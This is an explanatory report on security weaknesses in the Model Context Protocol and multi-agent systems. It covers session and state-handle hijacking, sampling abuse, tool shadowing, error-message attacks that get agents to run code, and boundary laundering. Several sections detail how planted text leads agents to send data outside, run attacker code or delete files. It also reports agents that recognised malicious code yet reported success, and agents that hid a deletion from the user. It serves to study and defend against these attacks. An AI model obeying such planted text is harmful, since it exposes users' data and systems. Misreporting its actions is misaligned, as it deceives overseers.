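- The server ran oatpp-mcp over HTTP. Local servers that exchange messages directly with the host program were not affected.
- The attacker could reach the server over the network.
- A real client received an identifier that the attacker had already seen, and its session was still open.
- The client accepted the inserted reply. Most clients accept only events with a number they expect, but many simply count upwards, so an attacker could send a batch with low numbers until one matched.

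The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification of March 2025 recommended, but did not require, that session identifiers be unique and cryptographically secure, so JFrog slightly overstates the problem when it says the identifiers violated a requirement of the protocol. The guidance of November 2025 made unpredictable identifiers mandatory. JFrog advises server developers to use identifiers with at least 128 bits of randomness, and client developers to stop numbering their messages in sequence. Its report does not mention a patch.

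### Two clients with the same request number

A server can also send one customer's data to another without an attack. The official TypeScript SDK had such a flaw, CVE-2026-25536, caused by the server relying on a number it should not have trusted.

The kit's server side used the number in each request's JSON-RPC identifier to match each reply to the connection waiting for it. The kit's clients number their requests from zero, so any two of them soon use the same numbers. This is harmless as long as the server keeps its clients apart. But suppose the tracker's developers create one transport object (the part of the kit that receives requests and returns replies) and use it for all their customers.

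| Step | What happens | Connection on file for request 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The pump company's client asks for the week's complaints, as its request 3 | Pump company |
| 2 | While the server is still searching, a competitor's client asks for its own open tickets, also as request 3 | Competitor |
| 3 | The server finishes the pump company's search, looks up request 3 and sends the complaints | Competitor |

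In step 2, the competitor's entry overwrites the pump company's. The competitor's client accepts the complaints because it is waiting for a reply to its own request 3, and its model treats them as the answer to an unrelated question. GCVE's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026), a copy of the maintainers' advisory, confirms that every type of request was affected. The mix-up required only a shared transport and two clients active at the same time with overlapping request numbers.

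Checking logins does not prevent this mix-up, because both customers are who they claim to be and the error happens after the server has accepted their requests. A malicious customer could make collisions more likely by sending many requests, but would have little control over whose data they received.

The advisory also covers a separate fault that occurs when developers share the server object, which contains the tools and the code that runs them. The kit stored only one transport for each server object, so when a second client connected, its transport silently replaced the first. Progress reports and requests for more input, which a server sends while a tool is still running, could then go to the wrong client. This happened silently only if the request numbers matched; otherwise the kit raised an error. Notices not tied to a request always went to the client that had connected last.

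The advisory is inconsistent about whether this second fault also affected final replies. It first describes them as correctly routed and later lists them as affected "in most cases". The details support the later statement. If a request arrived after the second client connected, its reply went to the wrong transport and the client that had sent the request timed out. Only replies to earlier requests were safe. A developer who relied on the advisory's reassurance about tools that only return results may therefore have been exposed.

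The two faults affected different set-ups:

| Set-up | Shared-transport fault | Shared-server fault |
|---|---|---|
| New server and transport for each request | No | No |
| Session identifiers, new server for each session | No | No |
| Session identifiers, one server for all sessions | No | Yes |
| No session identifiers, new transport for each request, one server | No | Yes |
| No session identifiers, one transport and one server for everyone | Yes | Yes |

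OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) lists versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 as affected and rates the severity at 7.1 out of 10, mostly because of the loss of confidentiality. An agent faces a further danger because a misdirected reply also contains text from strangers. If one of the pump company's tickets contained planted instructions, they would now be in the competitor's context too.

In version 1.26.0, released in February 2026, the kit raises an error when a developer connects a server object that is already connected, or uses a transport without session identifiers for more than one request. The server can no longer run that way, and the error message includes an instruction to create separate objects. This is a sensible fix because developers see an error immediately, while a misdirected reply may go unnoticed for months.

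In June 2025, the project-management company Asana told customers that a bug in its MCP server, not a break-in, could have let users from other organisations see some of their data. It took the server offline while it dealt with the problem. The bug may not have been the same as the one in the TypeScript kit, but it shows that such mix-ups also happen in commercial services with many customers.

### What the July 2026 specification changed

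The July 2026 specification removed the handshake and transport sessions, mainly for reasons other than security. Alexander's proposal cites the confusion about what a session covered and the repeated fetching of tool lists. Because the list could differ between sessions, a client could not safely reuse a list from an earlier session. An orchestrator with 20 agents and three servers had to fetch 60 lists, where three would now be enough.

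Few developers seem to have relied on sessions. Alexander's proposal reports that, of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source server projects, 90.0% did not use the session identifier in their own code, 2.5% stored application data under it, and 0.5% tied login data to it. A language model classified the projects, so these figures are approximate, and closed-source commercial services may differ.

Since each request now carries its own version and capability data, any of the operator's machines can handle it. The server replies on the connection that carried the request. If that connection breaks, the reply is lost and the client has to send the request again with a new ID. To receive notices of changes, a client opens a stream for the kinds it has chosen. A server that needs more input during a task can only request it in its reply.

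These changes remove the conditions for the older attacks. There is no session identifier to steal and no resumed stream that could carry someone else's reply. A server's tool list may still depend on the user, but it may no longer change as a side effect of an earlier request, so an attacker cannot switch on tools for another client in the way the older guidance describes. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) also tells servers that support only the new version to ignore any session identifier an old client sends.

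The old attacks remain possible wherever the old protocol is in use. A client that supports both versions will use the older one with a server that has not migrated, and the development kits still include session code for such cases. The transport that oatpp-mcp used is deprecated but still permitted. So the fixes to the Python and Ruby kits still matter.

The new design also doesn't rule out the mix-up in the TypeScript kit. That fault was most common in servers that ran without session identifiers, as every server does under the new version. The numbering rules forbid a client to reuse a request number while it is waiting for the reply, but two clients may still use the same number at the same time. A server that files connections under the request number alone could therefore still send one client's reply to the other.

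### Whether the risk has moved to state handles

State handles have replaced session identifiers, and an attacker may be able to steal them too. Suppose the ticket tracker prepares a large export of tickets and returns a handle that the research agent uses to download the export in parts. If a competitor obtains the handle and the tracker does not check who it belongs to, the competitor can download the export too. The Model Context Protocol's current guidance calls this state handle hijacking and lists it in place of session hijacking.

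Several security specialists think this makes matters worse. Pik (2026), in *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready*, points out that the session identifier used to travel in a header that the model never saw, so the model could not leak it. A handle is part of the conversation, which people may copy into tickets and chat messages. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, adds that planted text can let an attacker obtain a valid handle without contacting the server. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, in *The New MCP Specification*, an analysis from the internet security company Akamai, warn that attackers could guess predictable handles.

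Alexander had anticipated the objection in the proposal, accepting that handles will appear in places where session identifiers did not, but denying that this is a new kind of vulnerability. The flaw in the Python kit, Alexander argues, already gave any other user who could log in access through a leaked session identifier. Alexander compares handles to Google Docs identifiers, which are visible in web addresses and browser histories. Knowing one is not enough to open the document, because Google checks whether the reader has permission.

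This answer is convincing for servers that make such a check. If the tracker confirms on every call that the handle belongs to the logged-in user, a leaked handle is useless to a competitor, and Kale's "stolen credential" is not really a credential. Many widely used servers already work like this. GitHub's server identifies pull requests by number, and Linear's identifies issues by ID, without treating either as secret. Pik's comparison also makes the old design look safer than it was. Pik describes session identifiers as bound to the user or the network connection, but two official kits failed to bind them to the user.

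The critics have a stronger case about who has to do the work. When the maintainers corrected the Python kit, every server that installed the new version was protected. They can't protect handles in the same way, because the protocol has no concept of a handle and the kit treats it like any other string. Each server's developers therefore have to write the check themselves, for every tool that accepts a handle. They are probably most likely to forget it for short-lived things such as a browser window or an export, which never had access rules of their own. Alexander suggests that a later version of the protocol could let servers mark which values are handles. The proposal is meant for orchestrators that need to keep track of live state, but such a mark might also help a kit apply the check.

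A server without logins can't make the check, so anyone who has the handle has access. Alexander recommends random handles of at least 128 bits with a limited lifetime, and compares them to document links that work for anyone who has the link. Kale cites a scan from late April that found 12,520 MCP services reachable from the public internet. The protocol does not require a login by default, but the figure does not show how many of these services lack one, or how many use handles.

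Pik also describes the reverse attack, in which a malicious tool result gives the model a handle that belongs to the attacker. The pump company's agent might then save its findings where the attacker can read them. If the attacker has a separate account, a check on the user stops this, because the server will refuse the pump company's request to use the attacker's handle. The check does not help when one employee has two conversations, because the server identifies both as the same user. A planted instruction could then make the agent in one conversation use the handle for the other's state.

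A handle for a remote server travels over the network as part of a tool call, so a company's gateway that reads the contents of requests can detect it. The gateway can't detect an employee pasting a conversation into another application, or a call to a local server. Pik works for Backslash Security, which sells software that runs on employees' computers, and goes too far in concluding that only such software can detect these attacks.

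### State that passes through the client

Some servers will pass a task's state to the client instead of storing it themselves. When a tool needs an answer from the user before it can continue, the server may send the client a block of data recording the tool's progress, and the client sends the block back with the answer. But the client could alter the block before returning it, and Akamai's analysis warns that an attacker might use this to take over another user's task or reach another customer's data.

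In an example from the May announcement of the release candidate, a server asks the user to confirm the deletion of three files and returns a block of Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. The block contains the step number and the file names, and nothing in it prevents a client from replacing the names. If the server checked the user's permissions only on the first request, the user could now delete files that belong to someone else.

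The final specification, Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), is stricter and requires servers to treat the returned block as if an attacker had written it. If the contents affect permissions, access to data or the program's decisions, the server must protect them with a cryptographic check, such as a code computed with a key that only the server has, and reject any block that fails. The server should also include the user's identity, a short expiry time and a fingerprint of the original request in the block. The specification's example now shows a protected block.

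Zavodchik and colleagues complain that the specification warns developers without prescribing a method. That is still partly true, since developers can choose their own method and format. But the final text names two suitable kinds of protection and lists what to put inside the block, which is enough for a competent developer to work from. It also warns that these measures do not prevent a client from sending a valid block twice before it expires. A server that issues refunds after users confirm them therefore can't be completely stateless, because it has to keep a record of the refunds it has made.

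### Headers, metadata and caches

Gateways between clients and servers used to have to read the body of a message to find out which tool the client was calling. The new specification requires clients to copy the method and the tool's name into HTTP headers, so that a gateway can direct or block a request without reading the body. Zavodchik and colleagues warn that an attacker could send a request whose header and body don't match. Suppose the tracker's gateway lets some users search tickets but not delete them. A request that names the search tool in its header and the deletion tool in its body would pass the gateway, and a server that didn't check the header against the body would then carry out the deletion.

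The specification says that every server that reads the body must compare it with the headers and reject the request if they differ. The release candidate announcement already mentioned this rule, so the Akamai analysis describes a server that breaks the specification rather than a flaw in the specification. Such servers will no doubt exist. However, planted text alone should not be able to produce the mismatch, because the client software fills in both the headers and the body from the same tool call. The attacker needs their own client and a login for the server.

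Deployments that mix old and new protocol versions are more vulnerable. Older versions do not require the comparison, so a gateway that trusts the headers could let a forged request through to an old server. Under the Model Context Protocol's guidance, gateways that enforce rules based on headers should reject requests with an older version number or none. Following that guidance would cut off servers that have not yet migrated, so their operators have to keep reading message bodies until the migration is complete.

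Headers can also leak data. A server may mark some of a tool's parameters for copying into headers, and clients have to comply. The specification allows this only for simple values such as text and whole numbers, but an access key is also text. Zavodchik and colleagues point out that if the tracker's developers mark the wrong field, its contents become visible to every proxy and logging system along the way.

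Their warning about metadata is correct but less specific to the new design. Each request has a field in which the client describes itself, and an attacker can add false claims to it, such as about which customer the request comes from. A server that believed them could give away another customer's data. But the client used to supply much the same description in the handshake, and servers had no more reason to trust it then. The specification uses the field for things like the protocol version and the client's name, and still relies on the login credentials sent with each request to prove who the user is.

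The new rules on caching create another way to send a reply to the wrong client. Servers now have to label tool lists and the contents of files and other resources as public or private. The label controls whether a cache that serves several users may keep a copy. If the tracker's developers label a customer's document as public by mistake, a shared cache could give it to the next customer who requests the same address, without the request reaching the server that could have refused it. The maintainers avoided a similar problem with long-running tasks by removing the command that listed them, because without sessions a server had no safe way to decide whose tasks to include.

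## Requests that servers make of the host's model

Sampling is an MCP feature that lets a server request text from the host's model. It has existed since the first version of the protocol in November 2024, and the July 2026 specification deprecated it. It was meant to help developers who have no model of their own. Their servers can use the model the host already pays for, so the developers don't need an account with a model provider.

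### How sampling works

Suppose a customer's ticket complains that a pump fails at "about ninety pounds", and the reporting agent passes that phrase to the unit converter. The converter's code can't tell whether the customer means pressure or weight, so it asks the host's model:

1. The host calls the converter's tool for the reporting agent.
2. The converter writes a sampling request. This contains a list of messages and a maximum length for the answer, and may also contain a system prompt and a preference for a certain kind of model.
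3. The host may add context to the request. It may also show the request to the employee, who can edit or refuse it.
4. The host sends the request to the model as a separate call, outside the agent's own conversation.
5. The host may show the employee the answer before passing it on.
6. The converter receives the answer, finishes its work and returns a tool result, which the host adds to the agent's context.

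In a sampling request, the server writes the model's entire input, unless the host adds something. An attacker who controls the server can therefore set the model's task, rather than having to divert it from one, as with a poisoned tool description that the model receives alongside the company's system message and the employee's request. The server can also include made-up earlier answers marked as the assistant's. *Sampling*, the part of the Model Context Protocol specification that covers the feature, still gives the host the final choice of model and lets it drop the server's system prompt without telling the server.

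The server also receives the model's whole answer before any of it reaches the agent's conversation, whereas a normal tool call gives the converter only the values in the call. The converter can keep a copy of the answer and return something else, such as a correct conversion, so the conversation may contain no trace of the exchange.

If the host supports it, a server can also define tools for the model to use while answering. The server runs these tools itself, and they exist only for that request, so they do not give the converter access to the file store.

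### Unit 42's demonstrations

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested sampling attacks on a widely used programming assistant that it did not name. It adapted one of Anthropic's demonstration servers to offer a tool that summarised code. The tool sent the code to the host's model through sampling and returned the summary. For each attack, the researchers added an instruction to the tool's prompt.

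- **Resource theft.** The model wrote a short story after the summary, about 1,000 extra words at the user's expense. The user saw only the summary, because the assistant condensed tool results before displaying them. The story was visible in the server's log and in raw output that few users would open.
- **Conversation hijacking.** The model's answer included an instruction about how to behave from then on, which became part of the conversation. When the user next asked for improvements to the code, without the use of any tools, the assistant replied in pirate dialect. The malicious server played no part in that turn, so the effect came from text left in the context.
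- **Covert tool invocation.** The model called a tool that wrote its response to a file on the user's computer. The assistant mentioned this, but in the middle of the summary, where a user could easily miss it.

Of these, only resource theft requires sampling. A malicious server can put a lasting instruction directly into its tool result without first getting a model to write it. The file-writing tool belonged to the malicious server, so the test did not show an attacker reaching another server's tools. Unit 42 points out that another server could supply such a tool, but the model would probably have to call it from the main conversation, after reading text planted there.

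The study shows that these attacks are possible, but not how often they work. It covers one product, does not name the model and does not give the number of attempts. Its hijacking example shows only one later reply, so it is unclear how long the effect lasted. The researchers acknowledge that the story stayed hidden because of how this assistant displays results, and that other hosts may show the full text. They do not report whether the assistant asked the user to approve the sampling requests, which would have been a useful test of the protocol's main defence.

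### Context from other servers

In a sampling request, a server can ask the host to include context from that server or from every connected server. By default the host includes none. The option to include context from every server is the most dangerous part of sampling, because the converter could ask a question about the company's contracts and have the host supply them to the model. The host would send the converter only the model's answer, but the answer could repeat the contracts. This would violate the principle that a server should not see the whole conversation or look into other servers.

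If the host adds nothing to the server's request, the model's response can contain little that the server did not already have. Unit 42 lists data theft as a possible consequence of sampling but did not demonstrate it.

The host may ignore a request for context without telling the server, and the specification gives protecting sensitive information as a reason to do so. The maintainers deprecated both options in November 2025, before the rest of sampling. Servers should now use them only with clients that declare support. *Sampling and roots*, Model Context Protocol's guide for users of the official Python kit, notes that almost no client does. The risk is serious for a host that supports these requests, but few hosts seem to.

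### When a review is useful

The protocol's designers relied on the host to stand between the server and the model. A guide from Model Context Protocol (2025) says that the client has complete control, that separate model calls keep contexts apart, and that users can review and change both the request and the answer. It claims that this process "ensures security through multiple human-in-the-loop checkpoints".

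The specification recommends these checkpoints but has never required them. Model Context Protocol's *Client callbacks* explains that, with the Python kit, the host's developers write the function that receives a sampling request and runs the model, and the kit only carries the messages. If that function calls the model immediately, nobody reviews anything. The separation between calls is also incomplete, because the server can copy the model's answer into its tool result, which then enters the main conversation.

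Where a host does ask for approval, the employee needs to see the complete request, including any context the host has added. Unit 42 put its instructions at the end of the prompt, so a preview of the first few lines would not have shown them. The employee also needs some idea of what the tool's requests should be about. For the converter, a question about the meaning of "pounds" is plausible but one about contracts is not. Requests from a tool that summarises documents are harder to judge, because they could legitimately contain almost any text.

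Reviewing the request can prevent wasted tokens, but the employee also has to review the answer to stop confidential text from leaving, because nobody knows in advance what the model will write. In the specification's example of sampling with tools, which asks about the weather in two cities, the user has to give four approvals before the server gets its final answer. Most people would probably stop reading carefully after a few approvals. If an orchestration run takes place overnight, nobody is there to ask, so the host should refuse sampling requests.

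Unit 42 recommends scanning requests and answers for suspicious phrases, limiting their length and frequency, and keeping the conversation history out of them. The last two are more dependable because they work however the attacker words the request.

### Why the maintainers deprecated sampling

*Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (Van Gent, 2026), the proposal behind the decision, argues mainly that few clients support sampling and that it is hard to implement correctly, since a host needs an approval process, a way to choose models and support for repeated tool use. Security was not the main reason, but the proposal calls sampling the most security-sensitive of the three features it covers and counts less prompt injection and data theft as a benefit of removing it.

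Sampling still works. According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), the maintainers can remove it no earlier than the first version of the specification released on or after 28 July 2027, and they may keep it longer.

The maintainers advise server developers to call a model provider directly instead. The converter's author would then pay for the tokens and could no longer use the host's model. But the ticket's text would go to a provider that the pump company did not choose, and the employee could not review the request. A company that cares where its data goes should ask about this when a server drops sampling.

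### Asking by way of a reply

The July 2026 specification also changed how servers send these requests. Previously, a server could send a request to the client while a tool call was still running. Now it must end the call with a reply that lists what it needs. The client collects the answers and makes the same call again, with the answers attached and a new request number. The specification calls this mechanism Multi Round-Trip Requests.

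The main purpose was to make remote servers easier to run. Previously, one of the ticket tracker's machines had to wait for an employee to answer a question, and the answer might arrive at a different machine. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal, the wait could last days or even months.

The new arrangement also limits servers to making requests when the client has called a tool, fetched a ready-made prompt or read a resource. A converter that nobody is using can no longer send sampling requests in the background. Model Context Protocol's *Require Server requests to be associated with a Client request* (2026) argues that users will understand why a request has appeared and clients can better judge whether to answer it. A GitHub search done for the proposal found only one project that sent unprompted requests, a contrived example by the proposal's own author. The rule therefore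 hardly affects honest developers, and it removes a channel that a malicious server could have used.

It would not have stopped Unit 42's attacks, because each began when the user asked for a summary and the assistant called the tool. The Python kit's guide to Model Context Protocol's new method explains that sampling requests still reach the same function in the host with the same contents. The client answers them and repeats the call automatically, and the code that made the call sees only the final result. A developer who wants to log or refuse individual requests has to write a separate loop that answers them and repeats the call. Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results* describes similar automatic behaviour in the Ruby kit. Connections that use an older version of the protocol keep the old method.

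A server may make further requests each time the client repeats the call. Körbächer (2026) points out in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* that the protocol sets no limit on how often this can happen. The Python client stops after ten rounds by default, but one round can contain several requests, so a malicious server could still use many tokens. Hosts should therefore also set their own token limit.

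The simplest protection is for a host not to support sampling. A server may send a client only the kinds of request that the client has declared support for, and the Python kit automatically rejects any others. The pump company would lose very little, because few servers depend on sampling.

### Questions for the user

Servers can use the same method to ask a person questions, which MCP calls elicitation. The ticket tracker might ask which month's complaints to export, or whether the employee really wants to delete a ticket. Elicitation is not deprecated, so it will remain after sampling is removed.

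A server can ask the host to display a form, or it can send a link to a web page. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) forbids servers from using forms to request passwords, access keys or payment details. They must use a link instead, so that the secret goes straight to the web page and never enters the model's context. The host must make clear which server is asking and let the user decline. It must also show the full address of a link and get the user's consent before opening it.

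These rules help most with honest servers. A malicious one can ignore the ban and ask for a password in a form, and an employee may comply because the form appears inside an application they trust. The host could block fields with obvious labels, but an attacker can use a harmless-looking one. A server may also keep asking after the user declines, which could wear down someone who just wants to finish a report.

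An attacker can misuse an honest server's links too. Suppose the tracker offers to connect to its customers' email accounts:

1. An employee of the pump company's competitor, which also uses the tracker, starts the process and receives a link.
2. Instead of opening it, they send it to someone at the pump company.
3. That person believes they are setting up their own connection and approves access to their email.
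4. The tracker stores the permission under the competitor's account, which can now reach the pump company's email through the tracker.

To prevent this, the tracker must check that the person who opens the link also started the process, for example by comparing the browser login with the login used for the MCP request.

The tracker also can't verify that a person answered its question. A host's code may accept every request automatically, as the examples in the Python kit's guides do. A confirmation before a deletion is therefore only as reliable as the host. Körbächer notes that a malicious client can also forge the confirmation if the server leaves its block of state unprotected.

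The Python kit's standard server now applies the specification's protections for this block by default, with a ten-minute expiry. But if a separate gateway handles logins, the kit can't identify the user unless the developers supply that information. Without it, a block stolen from one customer might work for another. Developers who use the kit's lower-level server have to switch on all these protections themselves.

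## How planted text spreads between servers and agents

A malicious server can influence how an assistant uses other servers' tools, even without sampling. The pump company's three servers never exchange messages, but the same model reads text from all of them and can call all their tools. Text from the unit converter can therefore change how the assistant uses the ticket tracker.

### One server's text and another server's tools

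In tool shadowing, a description from one server changes how the model uses a tool from another. Suppose the ticket tracker offers a tool for replying to customers. The converter's author could add a made-up company rule to the converter's description, requiring any reply about pressure to also go to an address that the author controls.

1. The host loads the tool descriptions from all three servers, including the made-up rule.
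2. An employee asks the assistant to answer a customer whose pump failed at 90 psi.
3. The model calls the tracker's reply tool and adds the author's address to the recipients.
4. The tracker receives a valid request from the pump company and sends the reply to both addresses.

This is implicit poisoning across servers, so the converter's own traffic contains no sign of the attack. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) tested shadowing on three programming assistants, Cursor, Windsurf and Cline. The attack worked in most settings and failed in one, GPT-4o in Windsurf. The assistants did not check the parameters the model wrote before using them. Cursor and Windsurf also showed only a short summary of each call by default, so a user could easily miss an extra recipient.

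Some researchers use "shadowing" for a different attack, in which a server copies the name of a trusted tool so that the model calls the copy. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to MCP, that studies use such terms inconsistently. The distinction matters because a framework that refuses duplicate names stops the copying but not the converter, whose tool has its own name.

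Cutting off the converter may not be enough either. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a mathematical study of these attacks, considers a control that blocks only the server that supplied the hostile description. This control fails against shadowing because the harmful call goes to a trusted server. The company would also have to restrict what the assistant can do with the tracker after reading the converter's text.

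Tool results can have the same effect even if no server is malicious. A customer could write a ticket that leads the research agent to look up a supplier's contract in the file store and quote it in a reply, which the customer would then read. Both servers would have worked correctly, but the ticket tracker, which exists to send text to customers, would have sent out the company's secrets.

### The protocol's share of the blame

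Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, argue that the design of MCP makes such attacks more likely to succeed. They blame three features:

- Servers declare their own capabilities, and no authority verifies what they declare.
- A server can present its text as a user's message in a sampling request. Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue displayed nothing that would let a user tell the difference.
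- The specification sets no boundary between servers that share a host, so their results mix in the context without a record of where each came from.

The complaint about capabilities is the least convincing. Its example is a server that declares only resources and later sends sampling requests, but clients, not servers, declare support for sampling, and a client without that support can reject the request. The complaint about sampling matters less now that the maintainers have deprecated the feature. The third complaint is still valid.

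To measure the effect of the protocol, Maloyan and Namiot adapted tests from two existing benchmarks and added 137 of their own, for a total of 847 scenarios. They gave three models from 2024 the same tools and the same planted text, once through MCP servers and once through direct function calls. They then repeated the MCP tests with AttestMCP, an extension they had designed. These are the attack success rates:

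| Attack | Direct calls | MCP | MCP with AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text in a resource | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool result | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Sampling | Not applicable | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

Maloyan and Namiot summarise the difference as an increase of 23–41%. These are percentage points, and the range leaves out the smaller increase of 16.6 points for text planted in resources. Maloyan and Namiot also found that attacks using a single compromised server succeeded more often in larger set-ups, with a success rate of 47.8% when it was the only server and 78.3% when it was one of five.

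The protocol itself seems unlikely to cause such large differences. A model reads only the descriptions and results that the host extracts from MCP's messages, and an application that calls its tools directly also puts all of these into one context. If the tools, prompts and planted text were the same, the model should have read nearly the same thing in both conditions. Something else probably differed, such as how the test software presented the tools, and the study does not isolate it. The figures are therefore weak evidence about MCP in general.

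AttestMCP adds signed certificates that list what a server may do, a code that authenticates each message, and a label on each sampling request that identifies the server that sent it. It also requires the user's permission before data passes from one server to another. These measures add a median of 8.3 milliseconds per message, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to answer. But certificates and codes only establish who sent a text. As Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge, the converter's author could obtain a valid certificate and still write a poisoned description.

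Most of the protection against spread between servers must therefore come from the restriction on data. Maloyan and Namiot tested it separately:

| Data flow between servers | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| With the user's permission | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Blocked | 8.7% | 61.8% |

AttestMCP asks the user for permission by default, but its reported attack success rate is 8.7%, the same as for a complete block. If the researchers did block all data flow in that test, the extension's best result required preventing the assistant from completing about a third of the tasks it otherwise could. The researchers also assumed that users read every request carefully, and they did not test attacks on the extension itself. Simply instructing the model not to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation reduced the attack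 success rate from 61.3% to 47.2%.

The main cause of the weakness is the model. The large differences between models in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests can't come from the protocol, because all the models used MCP. However, MCP made it normal to connect an assistant to servers written by strangers, and it doesn't require hosts to track which text came from which server. A host that kept such a record could enforce rules in code instead of relying on the model's judgement. Hosts can do this without a new specification, because MCP lets them decide how to assemble the context. The pump company's host could already run the converter in a separate conversation with no access to contracts or tickets.

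### From one agent to the next

The company could also divide the tools between its agents, giving the research agent only the ticket tracker and the reporting agent only the file store and the unit converter. This is a sensible precaution, because a hostile ticket can no longer make the research agent open a contract. But the ticket can still influence the research agent's report. If it claims that nobody can assess the fault without the supplier's price list, the research agent may include this claim in its findings. The orchestrator, which has never seen the ticket, then asks the reporting agent to add the price list, which the reporting agent has permission to fetch.

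Security researchers call a program in the reporting agent's position a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) demonstrates an attack that exploits this problem by imitating an error message. An agent opens a file or web page and finds what looks like an access error, along with a remedy that involves running code. It reports the error to the orchestrator, which treats it as an obstacle to the user's task and tells another agent, one that can run code, to apply the remedy.

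Triedman and colleagues tried this on three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and smaller versions of both. A malicious web page got the systems to run the attacker's code in 45–64% of attempts, averaged over the models. These averages need some caution, because the paper gives an average of 58% for one AutoGen orchestrator, which is below the lowest of its rates for the four models (60% to 100%). Earlier kinds of planted instruction hardly ever worked in these systems. GPT-4o never ran such code when the user directly asked it to, but systems built on it did so in 58–90% of the web-page attacks.

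The safety of each model on its own was a poor guide to the safety of the system. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings beside it, but it reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the code. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, later tested a six-agent system on models of the same generation. Attacks through messages between agents succeeded in 31% of attempts, counting only whichever of three models was most vulnerable to each attack.

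Newer models resist planted instructions much better than older ones. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) took an existing single-agent benchmark and divided its tools among two to four agents under an orchestrator. They tested each model on 949 cases with no added defence. Attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases with GPT-4.1, 24.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and none with GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also refused more than half of the harmless tasks, possibly because it recognised the benchmark, so part of its resistance may be general caution. A low rate can also mean that a model is not very capable. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite succeeded in only 2.1% of cases, but it completed only 27.8% of the ordinary tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues add that GPT-5.5's score does not make it immune to attackers who adapt.

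They also describe how planted text can gain authority on its way through a system, which they call boundary laundering. In their demonstration, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to go to a colleague on Slack:

1. A database agent fetches the applicants' details, along with an instruction that someone has planted in the database.
2. The orchestrator has the details summarised and puts the summary into its request to a notification agent.
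3. The notification agent treats the orchestrator as its user, so the planted instruction is now part of a user's request.
4. It sends the Slack message and also emails the applicants' data to an outside address.

This worked even though each agent had a form of information-flow control that stopped its tools' output from changing its plan. The protection did not cover text from another agent. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in six coding tools, where a subagent receives text from the main agent labelled as a user's message.

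Having a second agent check the work does not necessarily help. In a staged case from *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), an orchestrator had one agent summarise a web page and another check the summary. The page contained an instruction to delete a file, and both agents followed it. Both also did their assigned tasks well, and the orchestrator gave the user a confident summary without mentioning the deletion. The checking agent was open to the same attack because it had read the same page.

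### When a cheaper model does the reading

Planted text does not have to contain an instruction. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) tested forged records on two widely used coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. They wrote 180 short fictional facts, stored each among other files, and added forged records that supported a wrong answer. A careful reader could spot the forgeries because they were older than the record they supposedly corrected and lacked a reference line that every genuine record had.

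In one condition, a strong model searched the files itself. In another, it had to delegate the search to a subagent and answer from its report. Claude Code used Claude Opus 5 as the strong model and Claude Haiku 4.5 as the cheaper one, while Codex used GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra. The table gives the number of wrong answers out of 180 for some of the forgeries:

| Product and forgery | Strong model alone | Cheaper model alone | Strong model with cheaper subagent | Strong model with equally strong subagent |
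|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, several forgeries together | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, correction notice | 172 | Not tested | 180 | Not tested |

Delegating to an equally strong model did almost no harm, so the errors came mainly from using a weaker reader, Haiku. When Opus 5 read the combined forgeries itself, it noticed the missing reference line every time, but Haiku's reports mentioned the problem in only 96 of 180 cases. Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in 54 of the 84 cases where the report left out the warning. It also did so in 21 of the 96 cases where the report included it, so Opus 5 was partly responsible too.

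Wang and Mannby go slightly too far in concluding that a system is only as safe as its weakest agent. When several forgeries were used together, Claude Code did considerably better than Haiku would have done alone. Their claim that strong models almost never fail by themselves also depends on the choice of forgery, because GPT-5.6-sol accepted the forged correction notice in 172 of 180 cases without any subagent. The researchers also forced the strong models to delegate, whereas in normal use an orchestrator might open the original file. The attack did not work in a code repository, where checking is easy.

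The tools resisted planted instructions wherever Wang and Mannby tried them, but training against suspicious commands does not protect a model from a plausible false record. At the pump company, such a record might lead to a report that blames the wrong part for a fault. In a small test on 40 facts, warning the system that the files might be unreliable reduced wrong answers from 15 to 1, and requiring the subagent to quote the original record reduced them from 15 to 3.

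### Attacks over several turns

A malicious agent can hold a conversation and adjust its approach to the replies, unlike a poisoned description or a hostile ticket, whose text is fixed. In October 2025, the Unit 42 team at Palo Alto Networks demonstrated such an attack, which it named agent session smuggling. The attack concerns the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), not MCP. A2A is an open standard that lets agents delegate work to each other, including agents that belong to different organisations. A session is an exchange between two agents that both remember from one message to the next.

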